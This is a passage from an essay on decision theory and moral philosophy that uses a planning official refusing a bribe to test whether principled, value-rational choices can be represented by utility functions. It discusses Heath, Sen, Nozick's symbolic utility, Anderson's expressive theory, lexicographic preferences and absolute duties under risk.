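| a₃ | 0 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.8 | 5.8 |

An agent who looked only at outcomes would choose a₃ and rank a₁ last. Her principles reverse the order.

### Principles and tastes

An economist might say that Heath has only added a taste for following rules, which could be counted among the agent's other desires. Tippit also reviews a model by the economist Timur Kuran that is closer to this idea. In it, a person who falls short of her values feels guilt, which counts against the satisfaction her choice brings.

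If a pill could prevent guilt, an official who refused bribes only to avoid guilt would have an excellent reason to take the pill and accept the money. An official who refused on principle would not, because accepting the money would still mean selling a decision. Nor does she enjoy refusing bribes. Someone who did would be pleased to be offered one, whereas she would rather not be.

Heath's formula also counts the principle separately from the utilities of outcomes. Refusing has the same n(a) whether or not the colleague signs the papers, so the official can know what her principle requires without estimating how likely he is to sign. But the formula alone cannot prove that she has a principle and not a taste. Because the probabilities add up to one, an economist could instead add n(a) to the utility of every outcome of the action and get the same totals.

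Heath therefore defends principles by pointing to what they explain. According to a philosopher's review of *Following the Rules*, Heath thinks individual utility maximisers cannot solve two problems. The first arises when each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, so that they may have no way to settle on one. The second is the social dilemma, such as bribery in a planning office. Heath argues that punishment, altruism, long-range planning and convention do not solve these problems. His alternative, which he argues is supported by game-theory experiments, is that humans have a general disposition to conform to norms and to punish people who don't.

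Heath's two pictures of decision-making give different results for the official. If she prunes forbidden actions before comparing the rest, no bribe can tempt her, but if she adds n(a) to each action's expected utility, a large enough bribe will outweigh any finite n(a). In Heath's worked example, n(a₃) is zero, the value he suggests for a forbidden action, and the agent would still choose a₃ if its expected utility rose above 13.2. The formula describes someone who gives honesty a great deal of weight, while only pruning describes someone who would refuse any bribe. Tippit complains that Heath's agents cannot break their norms or feel guilty about doing so. Agents who follow the formula can break them, though it does not represent their guilt.

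### Where the principles come from

Heath thinks that people take their principles from the norms of their society, and that each person has a higher-order preference that determines how much weight those norms get against her own desires. This account works well for an official in an honest department. Its implications are less clear for an official whose colleagues all take bribes and consider it rude to refuse, since the norms around her would not rule out the bribe as an option.

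Swindal (2013), in *Norms and Causes*, raises the related objection that Heath does not explain how a person decides when more than one norm applies to her. Heath does allow people to criticise norms, but only from within, by relying on some norms to question others. The official could use the widely accepted norm that public servants work for the public to criticise the custom of sharing bribes. But a tendency to conform would not determine which of the two she should give up, so she would have to judge which had the better reasons behind it.

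Heath also argues that rational people cannot reject norms altogether. On his view, thinking in language means following public rules, so anyone able to ask whether it is rational to be moral already follows them. The reviewer replies that some people seem committed to the principles of sound reasoning but not to the core of any morality. This objection seems right, and it also applies to Dreier's argument about means and ends.

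Acting on a principle also differs from giving in to temptation, although in both cases a person may act against something she wants. An official might judge that she ought to refuse a bribe and then grab the money. Heath denies that she would be acting intentionally against her best judgement. He would compare her to someone acting on impulse, or say that she overvalued the money because it was right in front of her, since people discount satisfactions much more sharply over very short delays. The reviewer thinks that people do sometimes act intentionally against their own judgement. Whichever view is right, Heath can distinguish an official who refuses from one who gives in, because the one who refuses is acting on her principles.

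### Whether anyone can act on goals that are not her own

Sen's claim that committed people may depart from their own goals has met more resistance than anything else he wrote about commitment. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), the philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that a commitment can change a person's goals, so that she comes to care about the prisoners as well as herself. But he finds it barely intelligible that a commitment could lead her to act intentionally on goals that aren't hers.

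His objection starts from the premise that people who act intentionally are trying to achieve something and believe that their action will help. If the official intentionally refuses the bribe, she must therefore have a goal in refusing, even if it is only not to sell her decision. If nothing she cared about moved her to refuse, it would be hard to see how the refusal was her action at all.

The philosopher Ann Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the agent's motivation comes from outside her, her action does not express her agency, but if it comes from inside her, her commitment has not displaced her goals.

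Sen answered Pettit in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a passenger in a window seat on a plane. Her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. She enjoys the sunshine and thinks the game is silly, but she lowers the blind. Sen argued that she recognises that other people have goals too and lets this limit how she pursues her own, without adopting the man's goal.

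Pettit could say that the passenger has a goal of her own, to be considerate. But the passenger doesn't treat it as people usually treat their goals. If she wanted people to have a better view of their games, she would have a reason to walk down the aisle lowering other blinds. She only wants to avoid getting in this man's way when he asks. If we call that a goal, the word covers both what people try to bring about and the limits they observe while doing so. Pettit is right that everyone who acts intentionally has goals of their own in this broad sense. But Sen's claim is about goals in the narrower sense of what people try to bring about, and the passenger seems a fair example of that claim.

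Cudd's own solution is a wider theory of agency that includes both commitments that serve the agent's goals and commitments that displace them. Some defenders of Sen appeal instead to goals that people share. A footballer who passes to a team-mate in a better position is doing his part in what the team is trying to do, rather than pursuing a private goal or serving a stranger's. This is a good account of teams, but it doesn't fit the official well, because she refuses alone while her colleague is ready to sign the papers.

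Her case doesn't need either solution. She holds the principle herself, so Pettit has no reason to find her refusal puzzling. The only question left in the dispute is whether her principle is one of her goals or a limit on how she pursues them.

### Whether commitments belong inside preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), raises a different objection. He thinks economists should use "preference" for a person's overall ranking of her options, after she has considered everything that matters to her. Her commitments help shape that ranking, so she isn't choosing against her preferences when she acts on one, and the official who refuses prefers to refuse.

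Hausman does not believe that people always prefer what is best for them, so he can agree with Sen that the refusal makes her worse off. On Sen's account in *Rational Fools*, she chooses against her preferences, whereas on Hausman's she prefers the option that is worse for her.

Hausman's usage has a practical advantage. An economist who knows a person's overall ranking and her beliefs can usually predict what she will do. If her commitments are separate from her preferences, the economist also needs to know how she combines the two, and Sen gave no general rule for that.

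In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. The official could rank her options by how much she would enjoy them, by her interests or by her principles, and then rank these rankings by which she would most like to act on. A single overall ranking can hide the difference between her and a colleague who refuses because he is afraid of prison, since he may also put refusing at the top.

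Hausman can reply that the difference between the official and her frightened colleague belongs in an explanation of why they have those preferences, and that economists ought to study such explanations. That answers much of Sen's complaint. Hausman and Sen could describe the two people in equal detail, and would mainly disagree about how to use the word "preference".

The disagreement is more than verbal if the official decides by pruning. Hausman can still place refusing above fifty million in her overall ranking and predict her choice correctly. But he would represent her as having compared the two, when she had ruled out the sale before making any comparison.

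## Acting to express a value

The official's refusal may express respect for the townspeople, even though it does not stop the building and leaves her poorer than she might have been. Some philosophers think that an act can be rational because of what it expresses. Robert Nozick argued that rational agents should consider what an act stands for as well as what it brings about. Elizabeth Anderson made the more radical claim that people act rationally when they adequately express how they value persons and things. On her view, outcomes matter only because someone who values people cares what happens to them.

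### Letting one act stand for many

Nozick developed his account in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, and published it in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He started from temptations of the kind Heath described, where a small reward looks better than a larger one because it comes sooner. A dieter can resist such a temptation by adopting a principle, such as never eating between meals. She then lets one biscuit stand for all the biscuits she would otherwise eat, and weighs the whole series against her health.

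Nozick thought this was not just imagined. If the dieter breaks her principle today, she has no reason to expect to keep it tomorrow, when the biscuits will be just as good, and she may be too discouraged to try. Similarly, if the official took this bribe, she could hardly trust herself to refuse the next one. Her principle also gives her a place to draw the line. No sum is obviously the first one worth taking, so unless she refuses every bribe, she may find no good place to draw it.

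According to Nozick, the official's past refusals count too, although economists advise people to ignore costs that they can't recover. Someone who knows she will go out on a wet evening to avoid wasting theatre tickets can buy them in advance to get herself to plays she will be glad to have seen. Similarly, the official can tell herself that if she breaks this principle after thirty years of effort, she is unlikely to keep any other.

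These reasons are all instrumental, because they support the principle as a means to good results over time. They would no longer apply if the official were retiring tomorrow and would never have to resist anything again. Nozick thought that someone in her position could still have a reason to refuse, because of what refusing means to her.

### Symbolic utility

Sometimes an act symbolises a situation that the agent cares about, and she treats the act as having some or all of that situation's utility. Nozick called this symbolic utility. He found the idea, never clearly stated, in Freudian explanations of neurotic behaviour. A compulsive hand-washer whose hands are already clean may be trying to wash away guilt. He badly wants to be free of guilt, and washing matters to him because it symbolises getting rid of it. Ordinary decision theorists assign utility to an act in proportion to the probability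 that it will cause a good outcome. Nozick added utility from what the act symbolises.

Someone who keeps supporting a policy despite strong evidence that it doesn't work, or who refuses to look at the evidence, probably values the policy as a symbol. Nozick suggested that some people support drug enforcement and minimum wages for their symbolic value, and other theorists have explained voting in a similar way.

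Nozick also thought that moral conduct has symbolic utility. Kant held that a person who acts morally acts as a lawmaker in a community of free and rational beings. Acting morally doesn't make her a permanent member of such a community, but it is what a member would do, so it can stand for being one. For the official, refusing a bribe might stand for being someone a town can trust. The more she wants to be such a person, the more symbolic utility she gets from refusing. Nozick admitted that Kant would have hated to rely on this, since it makes the force of morality depend on what people happen to care about.

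Unlike expected utility, symbolic utility doesn't shrink in proportion to probability. If the developer offered the official a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning the fifty million, the expected payment would be a tenth as large, but by accepting the ticket she would sell her decision just as completely. Nozick observed that people also care more about reducing the cases of some evil from one to none than from two to one. Similarly, an official who has never taken a bribe may mind the first one far more than a corrupt colleague minds his second.

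### Decision value

Nozick's rule for choosing combines three quantities:

- Causal expected utility weights each outcome by how far the act would influence whether it happens.
- Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by how probable it is given that the agent performs the act, whether or not the act influences it.
- Symbolic utility is the utility that the act takes over from what it stands for.

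Evidential and causal expected utility differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose an inherited trait makes people likely to get a disease and also inclines them towards a certain career. Choosing that career is evidence that you will get the disease, which lowers the career's evidential expected utility. But choosing another career wouldn't change your genes, so the link to the disease doesn't lower the first career's causal expected utility.

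In that example most people would ignore the bad news, but the choice can be harder. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick made famous, you may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take only that one, and nothing if he expected you to take both. You will almost certainly be richer if you take only the closed box. Yet the million is already there or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

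Nozick noticed that the size of the smaller prize affects people's choices. Few people would take both boxes if the open one held a single cent. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is proportional to money, someone who relied only on evidential expected utility would leave $979,000 sitting in the open box, which also seems rash. He concluded that it would be unreasonable to put absolute confidence in either way of reasoning. So he gave each a weight, w, and included symbolic utility as a third term. The decision value of an act A is

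DV(A) = w₁ × CEU(A) + w₂ × EEU(A) + w₃ × SU(A)

and a rational agent chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose several officials who trained with our official were offered bribes on the same day. She assigns a utility of 40 to their staying honest. She can't influence them, and the probability that they stay honest is 0.5. But they think much as she does, so her choice is evidence of theirs. The probability that they stay honest is 0.8 given that she refuses and 0.3 given that she accepts. The money has a utility of 30 for her. Refusing has a symbolic utility of 25 and accepting has one of −20. The weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

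| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility | 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Evidential expected utility | 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 42 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| Symbolic utility | −20 | 25 |
| Decision value | 20 + 8.4 − 8 = 20.4 | 8 + 6.4 + 10 = 24.4 |

She should accept on either kind of expected utility, but her symbolic utilities make refusing the better choice overall. This result depends on the amount of money and on the weights. If the money were worth 37 to her and everything else stayed the same, accepting would come to 24.6 and she ought to accept. If she gave 0.6 to causal expected utility and 0.2 to symbolic utility, accepting would score much higher than refusing.

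### Symbols that cost too much

People have fought duels to maintain their honour, and some died. They have also spent money to rescue a trapped miner when spending it on accident prevention might have saved more lives. In each case the act may have had enough symbolic utility to outweigh its results and give it the highest decision value. Nozick advised people to keep track of which connections are only symbolic, and to look for another act that means nearly as much and does less harm. He also hoped that many bad symbols would lose their influence once people understood where they came from. But he knew of no general test that separates good symbolic meanings from bad ones, and he acknowledged that such a test would require a further theory of which meanings to admit.

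Nozick's advice to find a substitute suits the hand-washer but would be strange advice for the official. She could not take the fifty million and then stand for honesty in some cheaper way, such as giving a lecture on it. Nozick could reply that some symbols are also examples of what they symbolise, as a tailor's swatch is an example of the cloth. Refusing a bribe represents honesty and is also an honest act, whereas giving a lecture on honesty only represents it. This seems right, but it makes the symbol look unnecessary. If honesty matters to the official and refusing is honest, she already has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what the refusal symbolises.

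Symbolic utility does add something in the case of the retiring official. If she wants to look back on a career without a single bribe, her last refusal means more to her than any one refusal in the middle. But then the developer could fairly ask whether she is thinking of the town or of her own record.

### Anderson's expressive theory

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that people value things in different ways and not just to different degrees. They love their children, respect strangers and admire paintings, and each attitude involves its own way of noticing, feeling, deliberating and acting. For Anderson, calling something valuable means that it makes sense for somebody to value it.

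She gave a fuller account of how attitudes lead to action in an article with the legal scholar Richard Pildes. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), define expressing an attitude as acting on the reasons that the attitude gives us. Parents who love a child treat the fact that she is about to poke a key into a socket as an urgent reason to stop her. The attitude also rules out some reasons. Anderson and Pildes, adapting an example from Korsgaard, compare three plans:

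- Someone avoids visiting her mother in hospital so as not to infect her.
- Someone avoids visiting her mother in hospital to spare herself unpleasantness.
- Someone avoids watching television to spare herself unpleasantness.

Only the plan to stay away from one's mother for one's own comfort is wrong. It is wrong because it treats one's comfort as a sufficient reason for staying away from her, which nobody who cared about her properly would do. Staying away can't be what makes it wrong, since the infectious daughter does that too, and neither can wanting to avoid unpleasantness, since the person without television also wants that.

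Anderson and Pildes therefore write expressive norms in the form "take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A". A norm for the official might be that she must not take her own enrichment as a reason for granting a permit. An official who has excluded that reason in advance can ignore the size of the bribe, as she could if she pruned her options in the way Heath described.

Anderson and Pildes deny that expressing the right attitude is a goal. They compare it to following the rules of grammar, which people do while talking about other things and without trying to maximise the number of grammatical sentences. A benevolent person aims at other people's good, not at being benevolent. An official who refused the bribe to display her integrity would be mistakenly treating expression as a goal. If she refuses because the permit isn't hers to sell, she expresses integrity without thinking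 about it.

They also do not ignore consequences. Someone who claimed to love her children but took no interest in what happened to them would not be expressing love. Consequences matter because people matter, and the attitudes we ought to have towards people determine which consequences count.

This leaves the official's norm less absolute than it first appears. Anderson and Pildes reject blanket prohibitions on types of action, and they accept that unintended consequences are sometimes bad enough to make it wrong to act on an otherwise good reason. Suppose the developer offers to give the fifty million to the town's hospital. The official would no longer be enriching herself, and she might be acting out of concern for the patients. To rule this out, her norm would have to forbid taking any payment as a reason for granting a permit, whoever receives it. An expressivist can defend that wider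 norm by arguing that granting a permit in return for the donation still treats the neighbours' legal protection as something for sale. But the expressivist would have to weigh this attitude against concern for the patients, and the theory gives no formula for doing so.

### The friend who would not sell

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gave a well-known example of an attitude that rules out certain exchanges. He observed that most people would refuse money to give up a friend, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Yet people move away from their friends to take better-paid jobs, and nobody is shocked. Raz thought the difference was symbolic. A job is one part of a life that also includes friends, and people may decide how to balance the parts, whereas someone who sells a friendship for cash shows that she does not respect it. Similarly, the official could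 leave the planning office for a better-paid job elsewhere without selling any decision.

Raz drew the stronger conclusion that a person who refuses to sell a friendship must believe that friendship and money cannot be compared. Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs his reasoning as an argument by elimination. The person must have some belief about how the two compare. She can't think friendship is worse than money or merely equal to it, since her refusal shows high regard for it. If she thought it better, she should be glad to buy friends for cash, and she isn't. Raz added that only people who believe the two are incomparable are capable of friendship, though in his view those who rank money above friends make no mistake.

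Chang doubts that friends must believe friendship and money are incomparable. Thinking that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar would hardly disqualify her from being Eve's friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so it is hard to see how believing in it could show a higher regard for friendship than for money. People may refuse to trade in either direction because they rank avoiding the exchange first, having the friend second and having the money third. Raz conceded that this ranking fits their choices, but denied that it describes how they value things.

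Anderson also holds that friendship and money are incomparable, but for a different reason. She thinks that comparing two goods has a point only if it helps us decide what to do, and that friendship and money play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them is pointless. Chang replies that Anderson assumes too much about what comparing involves, since we can judge that a friendship is better than a stick of chewing gum without measuring both in the same units or trying to maximise anything.

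Chang instead proposes that one good can be "emphatically" better than another. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than the million and would still be better no matter how many dollars the billionaire added. This need not be true of every friendship. Chang does not think her slightly forced acquaintance with her butcher, with whom she exchanges pleasantries, is worth more than a million dollars.

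Chang's criticisms seem to succeed against the claim that such goods can't be compared, but they don't undermine the expressive explanation of the refusal. Someone can believe that Eve's friendship is worth more than any sum of money and still fail as a friend by asking the billionaire for an hour to consider the offer.

### Who decides what an act expresses

The developer may see the official's refusal as a way of bargaining for more. If her colleagues all take bribes, they may see her refusal as an insult. An account that makes rationality depend on what an act expresses needs an answer to whether these interpretations count.

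For Nozick, what matters is the meaning the act has for the agent, whether she got it from her culture or made it up. On this view, misunderstandings can't make her irrational, but she can attach great importance to almost anything. Anderson and Pildes instead hold people responsible for the public meaning of what they do. Teenagers who honk a car horn at night to call a friend express a lack of consideration for the neighbours, whatever they intend. A foreigner who doesn't know he ought to shake hands may express disrespect without feeling any.

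The artist and philosopher Adrian Piper thought that Anderson gave other people too much authority. According to Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996), Anderson's book implies that a person cannot value something in a particular way unless she expresses that attitude according to shared norms. Piper objects that people often hide what they feel or express it badly. She recalls a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a jewel box containing a ceramic pin with a clown's face. Even if he chose badly, he may well love her. Piper also finds a tension in Anderson's position. Anderson says that people whose society lacks adequate norms for expressing their values should invent some, but then they must have those values before the norms exist.

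In their later article, Anderson and Pildes accept that someone can have an attitude and express it poorly, like a bumbling lover whose awkwardness repels the woman he adores. They still insist that an attitude has to show itself somehow, since a father who never treats his daughter's interests as reasons to help her does not love her. This requirement is more plausible, and the official in a corrupt department can meet it. She can respect the public even if nobody around her recognises her refusal as a sign of respect.

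Piper's other criticism concerns the phrase "makes sense", which Anderson uses sometimes in an explanatory sense and sometimes in an evaluative one. Anderson needs the evaluative sense, which she explains by asking whether people would endorse the value after a discussion in which they excluded nobody competent, applied reasons consistently and aimed at agreement. Piper imagines a man who has lived between three cultures and is an outsider in all of them. He has come to value solitude, silence and facing his own mortality, for reasons that other people think count against those values. He would see no point in joining their discussion and they would not endorse his values, but Piper thinks his values are still rational.

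Piper is persuasive about this man, but her test is lenient. She asks whether he can explain his values by his experiences, cite them as reasons for what he does, and hold them coherently. The official who refuses permits to members of a religion he despises could probably pass. Piper accepts that values can pass without being morally acceptable, so she cannot use the test to justify a refusal to anybody else. Anderson's discussion is meant to do that, but it may not exclude as much as she hoped. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review in *Hypatia* of her book of the same title, argues that her account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

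The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued that the linguistic meaning of a legal official's action is not part of what ultimately makes it right or wrong. Anderson and Pildes answered that he had confused expressing with communicating. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with a purse, though she doesn't want to communicate it. Adler replied that in that case the two sides were not really arguing about the same thing. His objection has little force against the official, whose reasons for refusing the bribe would be the same if nobody ever heard about it.

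### Whether the act still maximises anything

Nozick changed what the agent adds up, but she must still choose the act with the highest decision value. More of any term with a nonzero weight can always make up for less of another, so a large enough bribe can outweigh the official's principle, as it can in Heath's formula. Nozick could avoid this by supposing that refusing means more to the official as the offer rises. This is psychologically plausible because turning down fifty million reveals more about a person than turning down fifty. But the symbolic utility would then have to rise enough to offset every offer the developer could make.

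Instead of maximising, Anderson's agent asks whether someone with the right attitudes would accept this goal as a reason for this act. Several acts may pass this test. The official could decline the bribe politely or report the developer to the police, and if both adequately express respect for her office, she may rationally do either. She would not take one bribe to prevent five others, because she is not trying to produce as much integrity as possible.

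The two accounts therefore differ on when the official would have to reconsider. On Nozick's account, she would have to redo the calculation each time the developer raised his price. On Anderson's, she can ignore the price, but she would have to think again if he offered a different kind of reason, such as a new ward for the hospital.

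## Whether a utility function can represent an unconditional value

An economist might think it hardly matters whether the official sees herself as maximising anything. If her choices are consistent, they rank her options, and we can assign numbers to any ranking. She then acts as if she were maximising those numbers, which are utility as representation and needn't measure how well off she is. If this works for every consistent agent, value-rational action is another case of maximising utility, and Weber did not need a separate type for it.

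A utility function can represent an unconditional value when the list of options is short. If we rank everything the official could do from worst to best and number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, she will choose the one with the highest number. Representing the value becomes harder when the developer can offer any sum, and harder still when the official can't be certain whether she is selling a decision.

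### Strict priority

Elster suggested that economists could represent the absolute priority of a value by lexicographic preferences, in which lesser considerations only break ties. Boudon used this kind of ranking for the principle against theft.

In the official's case, let h be 1 if she stays honest and 0 if she sells the decision, and let m be the money she gains, in thousands of pounds. She prefers one outcome to another if its h is higher, or if h is the same and its m is higher. She will therefore take the better paid of two honest jobs, but she will not take a bribe of any size.

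The term h must concern only her own decision, since she would not take one bribe to prevent several others. It also cannot measure fine degrees of honesty, because she would then have to give up any amount of money for the slightest improvement, perhaps by hiring an accountant to check her affairs every evening. Her value rules out one type of act and otherwise leaves her free, so h needs only two levels.

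With only two values, a single number for each outcome is enough:

u = h + m/(1 + m)

The fraction grows with the money but never reaches 1, which is the utility of refusing the bribe and going home with nothing. Taking fifty million, for example, has a utility of 50,000/50,001, or about 0.99998. Under Heath's formula and Nozick's decision value, a large enough bribe outweighs refusal only because neither limits the utility of money. An ordinary utility function can therefore represent refusing a bribe of any size, at least when the official knows exactly what each choice will lead to.

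### A ranking that no numbers fit

The general claim that anybody can attach numbers to a consistent ranking is false, however. Suppose the official ranks designs for a building by how much daylight they leave the neighbours, and considers cost only when two designs leave exactly the same amount. This ranking is perfectly consistent. But if daylight and cost can vary continuously, no function can represent it. The economist Gérard Debreu published the proof in 1954. For this example, it runs as follows:

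1. For each amount of daylight, take a cheap design and an expensive one that both leave that amount. The cheap one must have the higher number, so there is a gap between their two numbers.
2. Both designs that leave more daylight must have higher numbers than both designs that leave less. So the gaps for different amounts of daylight never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. So each amount of daylight has a fraction that belongs to it alone.
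4. There are more points on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

*The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) generalises the classical condition for a utility function, which is that the ranking must have a "countable order-dense subset". This is roughly a list of options, possibly endless, such that whenever a person prefers one option to another, something on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. The daylight ranking has no such list, because each of the uncountably many amounts of daylight would need its own entry.

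Debreu's proof refutes the slogan, but an economist can still describe the official with a utility function, because the official has only two levels of honesty and money comes in whole pennies. Even the daylight ranking would have a utility function if she measured light to the nearest unit.

### Adding a small chance of corruption

Risk is a more serious problem. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the utilities matters, which means many functions can represent the same preferences. When outcomes are risky, the sizes of the differences between utilities matter too.

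Suppose an unfamiliar company offers the official £999,000 for some lawful evening work. There is a 1% chance that the developer secretly owns the company and that the fee is his payment for the permit. If so, she would count herself as having sold a decision, and a court would take the money back. The expected utility of accepting is

0.99 × 1.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.979

against 1 for refusing and staying honest for certain, so she should accept. In fact, she should accept for a fee of about £10.20. A function that makes certain corruption impossible to buy makes a 1% chance of it remarkably cheap.

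Giving honesty more weight helps. Replacing h with K × h, where K is a fixed number, changes the risks she would take but not her ranking of outcomes that are certain.

| Weight on honesty (K) | Risk she would never accept for any fee | Smallest fee for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% or more | about £10 |
| 9 | 10% or more | £100 |
| 50 | about 2% or more | about £1,020 |
| 99 | 1% or more | no fee is enough |

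However large K is, she would accept a small enough risk of corruption for money. If honesty has strict priority, she first compares her chances of staying honest and considers the money only if they are equal. She would then turn down the fee even if the chance of corruption were one in a billion, because accepting would lower her chance of staying honest from 1 to 0.999999999.

No function that assigns one finite number to each outcome can represent this preference under risk, because the preference violates the continuity axiom, a condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In the philosopher Martin Smith's version of the axiom, from *How to Model Lexical Priority*, if O₁ is better than O₂ and O₂ is better than O₃, there is some probability p at which O₂ is exactly as good as a gamble that leads to O₁ with probability p and to O₃ otherwise. Let O₁ be staying honest and earning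 £999,000, O₂ staying honest and earning nothing, and O₃ selling a decision and losing the money. If K is 1, p is about 0.5, but under strict priority there is no such p, because the official prefers O₂ to the gamble at every probability below 1 and prefers the gamble at exactly 1.

It isn't obvious that a rational person must obey the axiom. Martin Smith points out that many people think nobody should risk a terrible outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the odds. But he also thinks many of us would happily drive to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, despite a tiny chance of killing somebody on the way.

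### Utilities with several parts

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent who gives up the continuity axiom but obeys the others still maximises expected utility, except that the utility of each outcome is a list of numbers. She compares two lists by their first numbers and looks at the next ones only if those are equal. Refusing the evening work has expected utility (1, 0), and accepting it at a one-in-a-billion risk has (0.999999999, about 999). Refusing has the higher first number, so she refuses.

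Scoring corruption with an ordered pair is better than assigning it a utility of minus infinity. Martin Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three drugs, each of which will cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may choose any of them. If a death is scored as (−1, 0), the drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so she must choose the safest.

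*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies ranked utilities outside moral philosophy, to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

With Hausner's utilities, an economist can say that the official maximises utility even if her honesty has strict priority over everything else. But almost anything she does slightly affects her chance of becoming corrupt. If that chance is one in a billion lower in one honest-looking job than in another, she must take the safer job even if it pays a tenth as much. Money would influence her only when the two risks were exactly equal, which they hardly ever are.

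### Absolute duties under risk

Philosophers have raised the same problem for moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer asks what such a theory implies about an action that has some probability of being of the forbidden kind, and finds three possible answers. His example is the view that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person.

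If the prohibition on punishing the innocent applies whenever there is any chance of innocence, courts can never convict anyone, because they are never completely certain of guilt. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it will almost never apply. The remaining option is a threshold, such as letting courts convict when the probability of innocence is below 5% and enough good will come of it.

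In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against the threshold with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a skier who intends to start the avalanche, but killing one who doesn't know he will start it is absolutely forbidden.

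Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so shooting both is forbidden. An absolutist could say that you should judge each shot separately. But then you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which seems absurd.

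Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of suffering a wrong, so you may shoot both. Huemer responds with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways and save far more lives than he takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the threshold is 10% per person, he may destroy the city but not shoot the man. This seems to be a decisive objection to using the per-person rule by itself.

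Another reply is that a person's risks add up, so she may be permitted to take one risk but not the next. Huemer objects that a juror who once voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might then need stronger evidence in her next trial than the juror beside her would.

Some absolutists offer a third reply, that only intended harm is forbidden. This suits the official much better than the soldier. Huemer doubts that we can be completely certain of our own intentions, and adds that people may intentionally harm somebody without knowing whether he is innocent. But whether the official sells a decision depends mostly on what she does with the money in mind. If she judges the developer's application by the rules and has no idea that he owns the company paying her, it is natural to say that she has sold nothing. She could then have a strict rule against selling decisions and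 still take evening work. But she couldn't take the fee while deliberately avoiding finding out who was paying it, like the pilot in another of Huemer's cases, who bombs a city and says in his defense that he never specifically intended the victims to be innocent.

### Ways of living with small risks

Several philosophers have tried to make the mathematics allow small risks. One method is used in the formula for u. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. An agent may then never kill an innocent person for certain, but may run a risk of up to 10% of doing so to save enough people. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends an approach of this kind.

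Martin Smith objects that this forces us to value some people's wellbeing less than others'. If the total badness of headaches has a ceiling, the millionth person's headache must matter less than the first person's. The objection is strong when the lesser good concerns other people's lives or headaches, but weak against the official, because most people think an extra thousand pounds matters less to somebody who already has a million.

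Smith prefers to keep ranked utilities and let agents ignore negligible risks, an idea he takes from Chad Lee-Stronach. If the risk of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy falls below the cut-off, the driver may ignore it, and the headache counts again. But any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. The official's ordinary journey to work is very unlikely to happen exactly as it does, and an agent who ignored every improbable outcome would have nothing left to consider. Smith therefore suggests ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than merely improbable ones.

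In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) explains why the problem is so hard to solve. If some amount of good outweighs a small risk of breaking a duty, a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk. His solution, "Filtered Maximization", filters acts by how they score on duty before maximising anything, which resembles Heath's picture of pruning a tree.

Some critics think no version of expected utility theory can represent an unconditional value. In the standard theory, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on what else might have happened. Suppose the official accepts a suspicious fee and it turns out to be innocent. She may think she failed anyway, because she was willing to take the chance. An economist could include her recklessness in the description of the outcome, but the utility of that outcome would then depend on how probable the other outcomes were.

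The official's refusal of an open bribe raises none of these problems, since she knows what the money is for. But the problems show that "unconditional" has two meanings, which an account of her choices must separate. There may be no sum for which she would knowingly sell a decision, yet a large enough sum might persuade her to run a small risk of having sold one.

### Building the principle into the outcome

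So far h has been part of the outcome, although the building goes up whether or not the official refuses. An economist can represent her preferences only by counting "she sold the decision" as a result of her act.

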